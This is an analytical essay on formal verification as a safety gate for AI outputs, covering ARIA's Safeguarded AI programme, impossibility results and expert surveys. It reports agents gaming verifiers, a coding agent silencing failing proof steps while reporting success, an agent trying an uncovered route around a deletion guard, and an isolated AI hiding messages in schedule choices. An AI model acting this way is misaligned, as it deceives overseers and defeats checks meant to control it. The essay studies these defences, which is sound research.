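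Feedback and training can make the search more efficient. In the Forge experiment, feedback from the verifiers helped Claude get all 15 robot controllers through the checks. If a gap had been easier to reach than a correct controller, the same feedback could have led Claude to the gap. If training rewards a model for passing a gate, the methods that got through become more common, whether they solve the task or exploit a gap. The share of wrong outputs that fall in a gap may start at 0.1 percent and become much higher. The stock-trading system that Shah and colleagues imagine goes wrong in a similar way.

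*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* cites an earlier project in which a language model learned to get a program accepted by assuming what it was supposed to prove. It also cites an industrial report of a coding agent that silenced failing proof steps in a similar way and reported success. An AI system can do this without any wish to cause harm if a passing verdict is easier to get than a proof.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* assumes that any agent may make mistakes or game its objective, and requires its design to hold even if an agent behaves like an adversary rewarded for a passing verdict. Reviewers settle each specification before other agents work to it, and those agents may not change it. A separate agent repeats every check from a clean start, because an agent's evidence about its own work doesn't count. Most answers must also pass two separately built checkers.

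The project tested these defences with 61 deliberate defects. Forty-four were false proofs or errors in translating programs into logical questions, and the checking software rejected all 44. The other 17 targeted the rules around the checkers, for instance by changing a protected file or supplying tests that tested nothing. Fourteen of those got through at first. After repairs, the defences stopped all 17, but the repairs were written with those defects in mind. The list also contained only attacks that somebody had thought of. A plan to use AI agents as independent attackers failed because the agents' safety training made them refuse or stop.

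These results are consistent with HACMS and CompCert, where the proved parts held and the problems were elsewhere. They also suggest that the trusted base is larger than its definition implies. It has to include whatever keeps an agent from altering the specification or misreporting the verdict. In this project, that was unproved code running under the same user account as the agents. The strongest remedy would be to put these controls on a system the agents cannot change, but the project left that for later.

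An agent doesn't need to be malicious to look for a way around a safeguard. In one incident, an agent was cleaning up after tests when a guard blocked it from deleting some leftover work. The deletion was legitimate, and the agent tried another method that the guard didn't cover. A separate permission system blocked that attempt. The PocketOS agent had also found a way to complete a deletion that seemed useful to it, but nothing stopped that deletion.

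An outside observer often can't tell whether an agent made an honest mistake or exploited a gap, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* acknowledges that its data can't separate the two. Either way, an error selected for its ability to pass the checks is not an accident. An organisation that wants only accidents to reach its gate therefore has to limit this selection. It could send a task to a person after, say, five rejections, and avoid using the gate's verdicts as a training reward.

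Both measures have drawbacks. A limit of five would not have hindered Forge, which needed only two or three rounds, but it would have ruined the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. Agents there had to try many proofs that failed, but the specification left very few gaps for them to find.

### Why some safe programs will always be refused

If gaps are the problem, a natural response is to keep improving the rules until they accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. Pérez-Acle proves that this can't be done, however long the rulebook is, on three assumptions:

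- The AI system may submit programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on how long they run.
- The rule concerns what a program visibly does, such as "never delete the database", and not how its text is written.
- The gate accepts a program only on finite evidence that a machine can check, such as a proof.

The argument builds on Alan Turing's result that no method can tell, for every computation, whether it will ever finish. For any computation *C*, we can write a program that runs *C* and then deletes the database. This program is safe exactly when *C* never finishes. If the gate had valid evidence for every safe program, it could confirm that *C* never finishes whenever that is true. If *C* does finish, running it will eventually show that. Doing both at once would therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, which contradicts Turing's result.

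Such programs can be short and readable. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, there is no such number. A gate could certify the program as safe only if it had a proof of the conjecture.

It is also possible to build a safe program that a particular gate must refuse:

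```
look for evidence that would make the gate accept this program
if there is any:
    delete the database
```

If the gate accepted this program, the program would find the evidence and delete the database. A sound gate never accepts a harmful program, so no acceptable evidence can exist. The program therefore searches forever and never deletes anything, so it is safe, but the gate can never accept it. Pérez-Acle shows that the refused program needs to be only slightly longer than the gate's own checking code.

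Limiting how long programs may run removes the impossibility, because the gate can run each program up to the limit and check what it does. But for some programs, a checker that is always right must run for about as long as the program could. A faster checker must sometimes make mistakes or give no answer.

The theorem implies that a sound gate must refuse some safe programs, as Linux's built-in verifier already does. Such a gate refuses the same programs whether an attacker, a careless model or an expert programmer submitted them. The theorem does not imply that harmful programs will always get past a gate, since a gate that rejected everything would be sound.

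How much safe work a gate refuses depends partly on the rule it enforces. Pérez-Acle also examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Sound methods certified 98.2 percent of them for a rule against a forbidden action. For a rule about keeping a secret, they certified only 42.6 percent of the programs whose true status was known. Programs this short are a poor guide to real software.

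An honest programmer can often rewrite a safe program that has been refused. Adding a time limit or a bounds check may be enough to make a proof possible, and a language model can do that easily. Rewriting is harder for an old library that other software depends on, or for a neural network whose behaviour nobody can edit line by line.

Pérez-Acle shows that when a rule requires something to happen eventually, such as answering every customer, no gate can confirm compliance in every program that complies or violation in every program that doesn't. This excludes only a method that works for all programs, so particular programs can still be proved to comply. The HACMS researchers, for example, proved that their quadcopter would eventually act on every valid message.

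A rule check avoids the problem for many prohibitions because it can block the deletion only when the program attempts it. Every safe program can then run, including the one about Goldbach's conjecture. Refusing safe programs in advance is justified mainly where stopping a program partway would do harm.

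## A British research programme that changed its target

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British funder behind much of this work, has changed which harms it wants proofs to prevent first. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. ARIA first wanted to show that people could use powerful AI safely if the AI had to pass a mathematical check before acting. It now pays teams to use AI to prove that critical software can withstand attackers.

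### The 2024 plan: a gatekeeper for powerful AI

Dalrymple, the programme's director, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). An AI system would act in the world only through a "gatekeeper", which would check that its outputs come with a proof but may also accept weaker evidence.

To build one, experts would first write a world model and a specification with the help of an AI model, and people would audit both. Another AI model would then search for a proof that the system stays within the agreed limits. The system's training would make such a proof easier to find, and a backup controller would take over whenever the check failed.

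One candidate for a first demonstration was balancing an electricity grid, where supply has to match demand from moment to moment. The specification could limit the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Without that comparison, the controller could fail the specification because of a storm that would have hurt people anyway. Other candidates were supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. Dalrymple wanted fields that scientists already understood, where results could be compared with existing methods and a lack of trust was holding automation back.

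These demonstrations were mostly about reliability, but their larger purpose was to prevent catastrophe. Dalrymple hoped they would persuade the world's main AI developers to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers until society could defend itself against "rogue AIs".

Dalrymple modelled this as a game in which two players each choose gated AI or ordinary AI. Ordinary AI earns more at first but is more likely to end in an accident, which leaves both players with nothing. In this model, "accident" means a catastrophe caused by AI that nobody controls, not an ordinary failure such as a deleted database. Whether the players can agree to use gated AI depends on how long they would need to use it and how much of AI's value they would lose during that time.

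Suppose the players use only gated AI for ten years, get 16.9 percent of the normal value in that time, and get the full value afterwards. At the model's discount rate of 5.33 percent a year, the first ten years account for about 40 percent of AI's total value, so they give up about a third of the total. If gating lasts 30 years and preserves only 3 percent of the value in that time, they give up more than three quarters.

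In the first case, each player does best to use gated AI if the other does too, so an agreement could last. In the second, the players would not want an agreement at all. Dalrymple thought most people's expectations were close to the second case, and a successful programme was supposed to move them towards the first.

This was a lot to expect from a demonstration in one field. A proof about a grid controller is little evidence of whether a gatekeeper could handle a superhuman system with far more ways to act. If there were more than two developers, any one of them could also undermine the agreement by refusing.

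### November 2025: the machine-learning work is cancelled

The programme had three parts: tools for writing and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. ARIA (2025) planned to spend £1 million helping up to five teams write full proposals for the machine learning part, and then to give one organisation £18 million to do all of that work. That organisation would have adapted powerful AI models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers that a verifier could check.

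It would also have needed tight security. An AI system that reliably meets any specification will meet a harmful one too, so Dalrymple expected success to "substantially facilitate AI misuse in addition to reducing the risk of AI accidents".

ARIA stopped the selection in the autumn of 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November 28, Dalrymple said that each new leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same trend. A dedicated team had become much less valuable because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". He had already told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and Dalrymple quickly agreed. ARIA put the £18 million into the tools instead.

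There may have been other reasons. The 2024 plan listed as an open question whether Britain could attract strong enough applicants for this part, and Dalrymple did not say how good the proposals were. But his forecast has mostly proved correct for software. Claude proved 123 libraries free of crashes and formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, and ARIA did not have to train a special model for either.

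The evidence for the forecast is weaker for the physical part of the plan. General models have become good at writing proofs, but closed-loop proofs about neural controllers still cover only small networks. The cancelled work included training larger controllers to be easier to verify, and a model that writes good proofs doesn't automatically solve that problem.

Dalrymple also hoped AI companies would use the programme's tools to train their models. He argued that a model would find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A checker does make it much harder to pass off a false proof, but a model could still exploit gaps in the specification.

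### May 2026: from international agreement to resilience

ARIA then changed the applications too. Nine teams had started on them in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Oxford leads two of the projects. ARIA let the teams finish but dropped the planned second phase, which would have applied gatekeepers to physical systems.

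According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA changed the target because the plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption was false. A gatekeeper reduces the danger from AI only while people use AI through it. If an attacker can get an equally capable model without a gatekeeper, a hospital is still exposed to that model, even if the gatekeeper around the hospital's own AI is perfect.

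Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

| Part of the programme | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language for world models and specifications, and a proof checker | The same, for many more kinds of system and for large groups of AI agents, with the extra £18 million |
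| Machine learning | One organisation adapts powerful AI models to build gatekeepers | Cancelled |
| Applications | A gatekeeper for AI that controls a physical system, such as a grid | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |

In 2024 Dalrymple already wanted to use gated AI to make society more resilient to rogue AI, but that plan depended on an agreement to hold back other AI in the meantime. The new plan does not need such an agreement. If a company installs a server program with a proof that outsiders cannot break in, the company benefits even if no other company or country does the same.

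The role of proofs has changed as well. Under the old plan, the gatekeeper stood between a powerful AI system and the world. Now an AI system writes a piece of software and its proof, a checker accepts them, and the software then runs like any other program. The checker is still a proof gate for that software, but it doesn't restrict what the AI system does elsewhere.

Ammann says weak verification leads to two problems. People fail to prevent security incidents, and they don't adopt useful AI because they can't trust it. The first problem is mainly about attacks and the second is mainly about reliability. Both are fairly far from the programme's original goal of keeping superhuman AI behind gatekeepers.

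### What the new proofs are supposed to stop

ARIA put £20 million into the first round of new applications. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), is about attackers who use AI to find weaknesses in software. It cites Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old vulnerability in the OpenBSD operating system.

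One suggested project concerns WireGuard, which encrypts connections between devices. A company that uses it also needs software to decide which devices may connect to which others. ARIA suggests proving that, after any sequence of new devices, changed keys and withdrawn permissions, each device can reach only what the company's policy allows. With such a proof, an attacker who steals a laptop can't use an old connection that someone forgot to close.

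The same proof would prevent some accidents. If an administrator or an AI agent removes a laptop from the list, the software can't leave it connected. But if someone writes a policy that gives every device access to everything, the software will apply it, and the proof will still be valid.

ARIA deliberately excludes that kind of mistake. The call covers only attacks that exploit the behaviour of code, not misconfigured systems, deception of staff, tampering with software suppliers or attacks through physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the attacks covered by the call account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks.

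These exclusions also rule out the PocketOS token, the access controls that Amazon blamed for the Kiro outage, and malicious packages published under invented names. ARIA says organisations need other defences against these problems.

### Feasibility, timing and threat

ARIA gives several reasons for starting with cybersecurity, and they support different conclusions about what proofs are good for.

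Some reasons for the change concern feasibility. The attacks ARIA has in mind involve sending data to a program, so a proof against them needs only a minimal world model. DARPA's HACMS vehicles had already shown that such proofs can withstand professional hackers. AI models were also getting better at writing verified programs. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which ordinary language models produced a verified program for 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in a tool for Rust and 27 percent in Lean. For physical systems, Ammann warns that it may not be possible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a grid stable, and the programme is exploring neural certificates instead.

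Dalrymple also expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought, which made quick results more valuable. That favours software, because a team can test and replace a program much faster than a grid controller. The new teams work in eight-week cycles, while a grid operator would probably want much longer trials before giving a new controller any real control of the grid.

Neither reason has much to do with attackers, so a programme concerned only with accidents could also have chosen software, such as the deletion rules that would have protected PocketOS's data. But because of the threat from attackers, ARIA's examples are encrypted connections and the SSH servers that administrators use to log in to remote machines.

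The new programme only weakly supports the idea that proofs are most useful against ordinary error. Its broad aim includes reliability, but ARIA chose a first target where an attacker is searching for flaws. This choice fits the argument that tests work much better against random faults than against a determined attacker.

The change of target doesn't show that ARIA considers accidents less important. The agency funds work that is unlikely to happen without it, and narrower access tokens and off-site backups don't need a research programme. ARIA cancelled the second phase before any team could try a physical demonstration, so it didn't abandon physical systems because a demonstration had failed. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications and is considering another call for proposals in 2027. The programme ends that December, which would leave little time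 for a physical demonstration.

All of these reasons come from ARIA, and an agency has an interest in presenting a change of plan as a response to progress. But the decisions do fit the explanation, since ARIA moved money away from skills that general models were acquiring and towards tools that those models could use.

### Eight projects and a red team

By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The work on containing agents is closest to the original gatekeeper idea, and it could help against accidents as well as attacks.

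In its call, ARIA expected to fund three to six teams with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. Eight awards at the bottom of that range would use the whole £20 million, so some are probably smaller, unless ARIA has added money. In late November, ARIA's *Funding* page still invited new teams to apply.

Each team spends six weeks building a component and proving it secure. An independent Red Team, which can watch the work throughout, then has a week to try to break it. The builders spend the last week studying the results and choosing their next target. According to the call, verified software can still have gaps, which the Red Team is there to find. Teams must also publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can look for gaps too.

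The first cycle was due to start on September 1 and end in late October. ARIA has announced the projects but no finished component or Red Team report, so there is no evidence yet on whether the new approach works.

The older parts of the programme have produced more, though nothing that controls a physical system. By August, seven of the 22 projects on the underlying mathematics had closed and the rest were still active, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. One of the original application teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. It is now working with companies to build and test tools based on the models.

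## Whether accident-focused and catastrophe-focused views rank provable safety differently

People with an accident-focused view of AI safety expect most of the damage to come from ordinary errors, such as deleted databases, incorrect code or wrong decisions by automated controllers. People with a catastrophe-focused view worry mainly about harm on the scale of millions of deaths, usually from deliberate misuse or from AI systems that pursue their own aims.

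A simple prediction is that people focused on accidents will rank provable safety higher than people focused on catastrophes. Many accidents break a rule that can be written in a line or two, such as keeping at least one copy of the data. The worst harms are often much harder to specify. Nobody has a formal definition of manipulating a person or of a dangerous new pathogen, so a gate would have no specification to check outputs against.

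This prediction seems incomplete, because the best-known advocates don't fit it. Tegmark, Omohundro and Dalrymple were mainly concerned with hostile or rogue AI, while Shah and colleagues left ordinary mistakes largely to standard safety engineering. These are only a few authors, and people who study catastrophe also disagree about priorities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites one work that treats catastrophe from superintelligence as a significant research priority and another that favors putting resources into more peripheral systems first.

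### What a proof gate would be worth

It considers only whether people can write the rules. The value of a proof gate also depends on how much harm is at stake and on what other safeguards would have prevented anyway:

```
value = expected loss
        × share of it that a specification can express
        × share of that which cheaper safeguards leave
        × share of the remainder which proof removes
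```

The numbers in the next table are invented, and only show how the formula works.

| Input | Accidents | Catastrophe | Reason for the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 100 | 1,000 | Catastrophes are rarer but far larger |
| Share a specification can express | 0.4 | 0.02 | The worst harms are hard to define |
| Share cheaper safeguards leave | 0.2 | 0.8 | Permissions and backups stop many accidents, but an adversary looks for ways around them |
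| Share of the remainder proof removes | 0.9 | 0.5 | An adversary also looks for gaps in the specification |
| **Value** | **7.2** | **8** | |

Catastrophe comes out slightly ahead, even though a specification covers a share of it that is 20 times smaller. The larger expected loss and the weakness of the cheaper safeguards more than make up for this. But the result is fragile, and a modest change to one input can reverse the order:

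| Change | Accidents | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 8 |
| Cheaper safeguards leave 25 percent of the specifiable accident losses, not 20 | 9 | 8 |
| Cheaper safeguards leave only 10 percent of them | 3.6 | 8 |
| A specification can express 1 percent of the catastrophic losses, not 2 | 7.2 | 4 |
| The expected loss from catastrophe is 5,000, not 1,000 | 7.2 | 40 |

Nobody knows any of these inputs to within a few percentage points. Two people who agree about how proofs work could still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks backups are slightly less reliable than the other does.

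Two of the inputs also tend to offset each other, because a server can often enforce a precisely stated rule with a rule check, as at PocketOS. Suppose better specifications raise the share of accident losses they cover from 40 to 60 percent, but rule checks based on them halve the losses that remain after cheaper safeguards. The value of proofs then falls from 7.2 to 5.4. Rules that are easy to write make accidents look suitable for proofs, but they can also make proofs less necessary.

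### Ranking proofs against the alternatives

The totals of 7.2 and 8 could help a funder who cares about both kinds of harm decide where to use proofs first, but a specialist can't use them to decide how high to rank proofs. Someone who works only on accidents compares proofs with other ways to prevent accidents, and the expected loss of 100 multiplies the value of each option equally, so it doesn't affect their order. The useful figure is the share of the loss that proofs remove, which is 7.2 percent for accidents and 0.8 percent for catastrophe. On this measure, the simple prediction is right, because the share is nine times larger for accidents.

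Even so, proofs may not rank high among ways to reduce accident losses. With the same invented numbers, cheaper safeguards such as permissions and backups remove 32 percent of those losses, more than four times as much as proofs. They remove only 0.4 percent of the catastrophe losses, half as much as proofs. So an accident-focused person would rank these safeguards above proofs, and a catastrophe-focused person would do the reverse.

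A catastrophe-focused person would instead compare proofs with work on the 98 percent of the loss that no specification can express. Reducing that part by 1 percent would be worth 9.8, more than the proofs. Proofs could therefore rank second under both views, for different reasons.

Cost can change the order again. Suppose the tools for writing and checking proofs cost 4 units, and the specifications and world models cost another 1 unit for accidents or 4 for catastrophe. A gate against accidents then gives 7.2 for 5 units, or 1.44 per unit of cost, and a gate against catastrophe gives 8 for 8 units, or 1 per unit. If AI companies build the tools anyway, as they increasingly do, only the cost of specifications and world models remains, and the ratios rise to 7.2 for accidents and 2 for catastrophe. Both gates save the same 4 units, but the ratio rises more for accidents because their specifications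 and world models cost less.

### Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds on closed and open domains

Of the invented figures, people most dispute the 2 percent, the share of catastrophic loss that a specification can express. It is the main subject of an exchange between Ammann and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their proposal.

Ammann has in mind AI systems that are more capable than those that could greatly help a malicious person cause large-scale harm, but not so capable that they could discover new physics in simulation and exploit it. Even talking to such a system might be unsafe, because it might be able to model and exploit human psychology. It might also copy itself out of its developer's computers or do research that improves its own abilities.

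But Ammann also says the approach works best in fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate. Good candidates include electricity grids, supply chains and research management. Ammann doesn't consider it promising for making chatbots safe, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates defend the feasibility of provable safety by talking about closed, well-understood domains and leaving out natural language, but defend its importance by saying that the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI. Hatfield-Dodds concedes that these two arguments often come from different people, but calls the approach "vaporware" and wants to see a demonstration.

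Another critic broadly agreed and asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. Advocates could avoid the problem by using such systems only for tasks with provable answers, but in that case the critic wanted an estimate of how much economically valuable work those tasks represent.

Ammann's best answer is that a dangerous AI system can work on a harmless task. Engineers could isolate a system that is too dangerous to talk to and accept only one kind of output from it, such as a schedule for power stations. Nobody would need a model of psychology, because the system would never talk to anyone.

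A checked schedule could still carry a hidden message if the system can choose among many safe schedules. Ammann would therefore ask for a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

This protection weakens quickly when many answers are acceptable. If the specification allows 1,024 correct schedules, the choice among them can carry ten bits of information. 1,000 such choices can carry 10,000 bits, enough for about 200 words of text. Ammann suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry when it is too hard to prove that only one answer is acceptable.

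This answer removes the apparent contradiction, but it excludes most of what people now use AI for, including conversation and open-ended work on a computer. It also protects people only from the isolated copy, not from equally capable systems elsewhere. Concern about those other systems led ARIA to change its aim.

### Specifying a step on the way to catastrophe

Ammann's other main answer is stronger. Verified software in critical infrastructure would limit the damage that a hostile person or AI system could do, whoever built that AI. Nobody has to specify the catastrophe itself. For example, an attacker who wants to black out a country may first have to break into a grid operator's computers, and a proof that nobody can log in without the right credentials blocks that route.

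If that is right, 2 percent may be far too low. The relevant share is the part of the expected loss that depends on at least one step a specification can rule out. If a quarter of the catastrophic loss depends on breaking into software and the other inputs stay the same, the value of proofs rises from 8 to 100. The other inputs would probably change too. An attacker who can't exploit the software may deceive an employee instead, so proofs would remove less of the remainder.

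Ammann applies the same idea to biology. Predicting everything a virus does in the body may be impossible, but a virus has to get into human cells to infect anyone. A screening system could compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and block production of the DNA unless it can show that no pair would let the virus in. This requires modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane.

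The rule is deliberately too strict and would block some useful gene therapies. Ammann would handle such cases by preparing antibodies against the risky proteins, and admits that the whole plan is too hard for current technology. The rule also covers only one route to harm, since some bacteria cause disease without entering cells. But it is a serious reply to Dickson's argument that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a body for years.

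A third use is to help rivals trust each other. If developers agreed to limit the computing power used to train a model, each could prove that it had kept to the limit. Some proofs can do this without revealing anything else about the training. The other developers would still need to trust the hardware that recorded the computation.

Hatfield-Dodds could accept most of this and still object to how advocates describe the benefits. A proof that a server rejects false credentials is as valuable as a secure server. That value may be great, but fear of superhuman AI doesn't increase it unless secure servers would hold such an AI back. Advocates should then base their claims on the systems they can verify and the attacks those systems would stop.

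Work since the exchange has partly met the demand for a demonstration. At that time, the best success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year, and Ammann had to argue that AI would soon make large-scale verification affordable. The proofs for 123 libraries support Ammann's forecast for software. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated a gate that makes it safe to use an AI system too dangerous to talk to.

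Hatfield-Dodds is less convincing in arguing that runtime monitoring, which both sides support, would be pointless if engineers really had a guarantee. A monitor can detect when the world model behind the guarantee is wrong, as with the car on the wet road. Ammann claims only that proofs deserve serious investment alongside other approaches, not that they give complete safety or solve every AI risk.

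### Fifty-three experts on 105 research areas

Surveys can show how experts rank formal verification, but the three most relevant ones don't compare the answers of accident-focused and catastrophe-focused people, so they don't directly test the simple prediction.

The most useful is by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked experts to rate the ones they knew about, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each expert responded to two statements about an area:

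- **Importance:** solving its main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

They multiplied the two average scores to rank the 76 areas that had enough ratings. Formal verification of AI systems came 54th.

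| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |
| Control theory applications in AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 72 |

On average, the experts leaned towards agreeing that formal verification is important but were neutral about whether $10 million would achieve much. Agent monitoring, which doesn't require a proof, scored considerably higher on both questions.

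Formal verification's exact rank means little because only 11 experts rated it, and if one of them had given it two more points for tractability, it would have moved up four places. Fifty-three of the 515 people invited took part. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise, which may have raised the scores of every area, since people often value their own field.

The definitions matter more when comparing accidents with catastrophes. The deletion at PocketOS was far too small to count as severe harm, but a disaster like either 737 MAX crash would count if AI caused it. The importance score therefore omits much of what an accident-focused person wants to prevent, unless the expert added up many small accidents. It also doesn't distinguish a large accident from a deliberate attack that kills the same number of people.

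The survey closed in March 2025, before AI models had written most of the large proofs that now exist, so experts might give a higher tractability score today. Another problem is that the area's name, "Formal verification of AI systems", suggests proofs about the AI system itself, but a proof gate requires proofs only about its outputs. Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that proving things about the inner workings of large models is out of reach.

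### A split over verifiable architectures

The related area, "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures", produced the widest disagreement in the survey. Twelve experts rated its importance, with an average of 3.92 and a variance of 2.63. Only two sets of whole-number scores from 1 to 5 fit those figures:

- seven 5s, two 4s, one 2 and two 1s
- eight 5s, three 2s and one 1

Either way, most of the experts gave it the highest possible score, and three or four gave it one of the two lowest. Hardly anyone held a moderate opinion, although the average score was 3.92. The experts agreed more about the importance of monitoring AI agents, where the variance was only 0.5.

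The split might reflect different views about which harms matter, but it could equally reflect disagreement about whether verifiable architectures would work or what the term means. O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask respondents which harms they feared most, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

### Ninth on an AI security agenda

Formal verification did better in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society helped rank the areas where progress would do most for AI security. "Formal verification of security properties" came ninth for importance but was not among the six areas they considered most cost-effective.

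The description of this area resembles a proof gate, since it calls for provable mechanisms that stop an AI system from taking specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without authorisation. The agenda groups it with work on AI agents under "adversarial pressure", so the people who ranked it were thinking more about attackers and misbehaving agents than about honest mistakes. This counts slightly against the simple prediction, because a group concerned with adversaries ranked proofs in its top ten.

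But a simpler safeguard ranked higher there too. Permission frameworks for AI agents came third, while research on generating more secure code came fifth. The experts may have seen permissions as a foundation for proofs, because proving that an agent stays within its permissions is useful only if someone has set the right ones.

The ninth place doesn't contradict the 54th place in the earlier survey, because the two groups chose from different lists, and one considered AI security while the other considered severe harm of any kind from AI. Gekker and colleagues also have commercial interests in the subject. One of them co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents, and they disclose that the recommendations on agents, including formal verification, could expand its market. They say, though, that the outside experts determined the ranking, and that independent reviewers at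 RAND, the research organisation where several of the team work, knew about the conflicts when they assessed the agenda.

### How severe do experts think ordinary failures are?

The largest of the three surveys covers harms but not solutions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts about 24 AI risks. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

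For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, the levels run from negligible to catastrophic, and an expert who expected several types of harm was supposed to use the most severe. A financial loss between $10,000 and $1 million is minor on this scale. The 346 deaths in the 737 MAX crashes would be severe, one level below catastrophic. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses would be catastrophic.

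The category closest to ordinary error is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers AI systems that fail to work reliably when conditions vary. The experts did not rate it among the five most severe risks. Their top five included weapons and cyberattacks, which they gave an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and a 21 percent chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments take no new measures. Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's, was also outside the top five by average severity, but the experts gave it about a 17 percent chance of catastrophe.

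The experts also considered a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 12 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 9 percent for misalignment, and was between 5 and 10 percent for robustness failures. On these estimates, unreliable AI is less likely to cause a catastrophe than deliberate attack, but possibly not much less likely than misalignment.

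That could reverse the ranking in the formula. In the invented numbers, the expected loss from catastrophe was ten times that from accidents. If it were only twice as large, the value of proofs against catastrophe would fall from 8 to 1.6, below the 7.2 for accidents. The survey doesn't measure expected loss precisely enough to show which ratio is more accurate.

The probabilities may also be too high. Some experts volunteered for the survey, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They cite forecasting tournaments with estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, although the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths.

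The categories overlap too. One expert's example of misalignment was a coding agent that drops a table from a production database. The expert argued that the agent was pursuing a subtask it had set itself, and that this counts as an AI goal in conflict with a human one. Someone else could call the same event an accident. If experts disagree about where such cases belong, the scores for misalignment partly measure ordinary error.

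Saeri and colleagues say they didn't ask which measures would work or how much they would cost, so their survey helps to estimate only the first input in the formula, the expected loss. To test the prediction directly, researchers could ask each person to divide the harm they expect among ordinary error, misuse and AI systems with aims of their own, and then to rank proofs against permissions, testing and monitoring for each kind of harm. If accident-focused people ranked proofs higher only for accidents, and everyone agreed about the rest, the disagreement would be about which harms to expect. If people also disagreed about how well proofs work, their different expectations of harm wouldn't fully explain the disagreement.

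### Accidents that are themselves catastrophes

Some accidents could also be enormous, whereas the simple prediction treats them as small. Experts in the Delphi study rated dangerous capabilities the most severe risk, and this category includes mass harm from a failure in an AI system as well as from misuse and misalignment. One expert imagined an AI system that runs laboratory experiments to solve a human problem, creates a dangerous virus and lets it escape, though nobody intends any harm.

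An ordinary mistake can also become catastrophic when many organisations rely on the same model. Suppose 1,000 power companies use the same AI controller, and each copy has a 1 percent chance per year of a fault that cuts off electricity. If the faults are independent, about ten companies fail in a typical year, usually at different times, and neighbouring companies can help. If the fault is in the shared model and the same conditions trigger it everywhere, there is a 1 percent chance each year that all 1,000 fail at once.

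Independent faults and a shared fault both cause an average of ten failures a year, but the shared fault does far more harm. When everyone fails together, nobody has power to spare, so the damage grows faster than the number of failures. If it grows with the square of that number, the expected harm is about 110 units a year with independent faults and 10,000 with a shared one. Records of past accidents may give no warning of the shared failure, because it happens only once a century on average.

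Proofs have a clear advantage here because one proof about the shared controller protects all 1,000 companies, so each pays only a small part of the cost. The specification may also be ordinary, like the in-bounds rule that CrowdStrike's component broke. A catastrophe-focused person who worries about failures like this has more at stake than an accident-focused person, and the same reason to value proofs.

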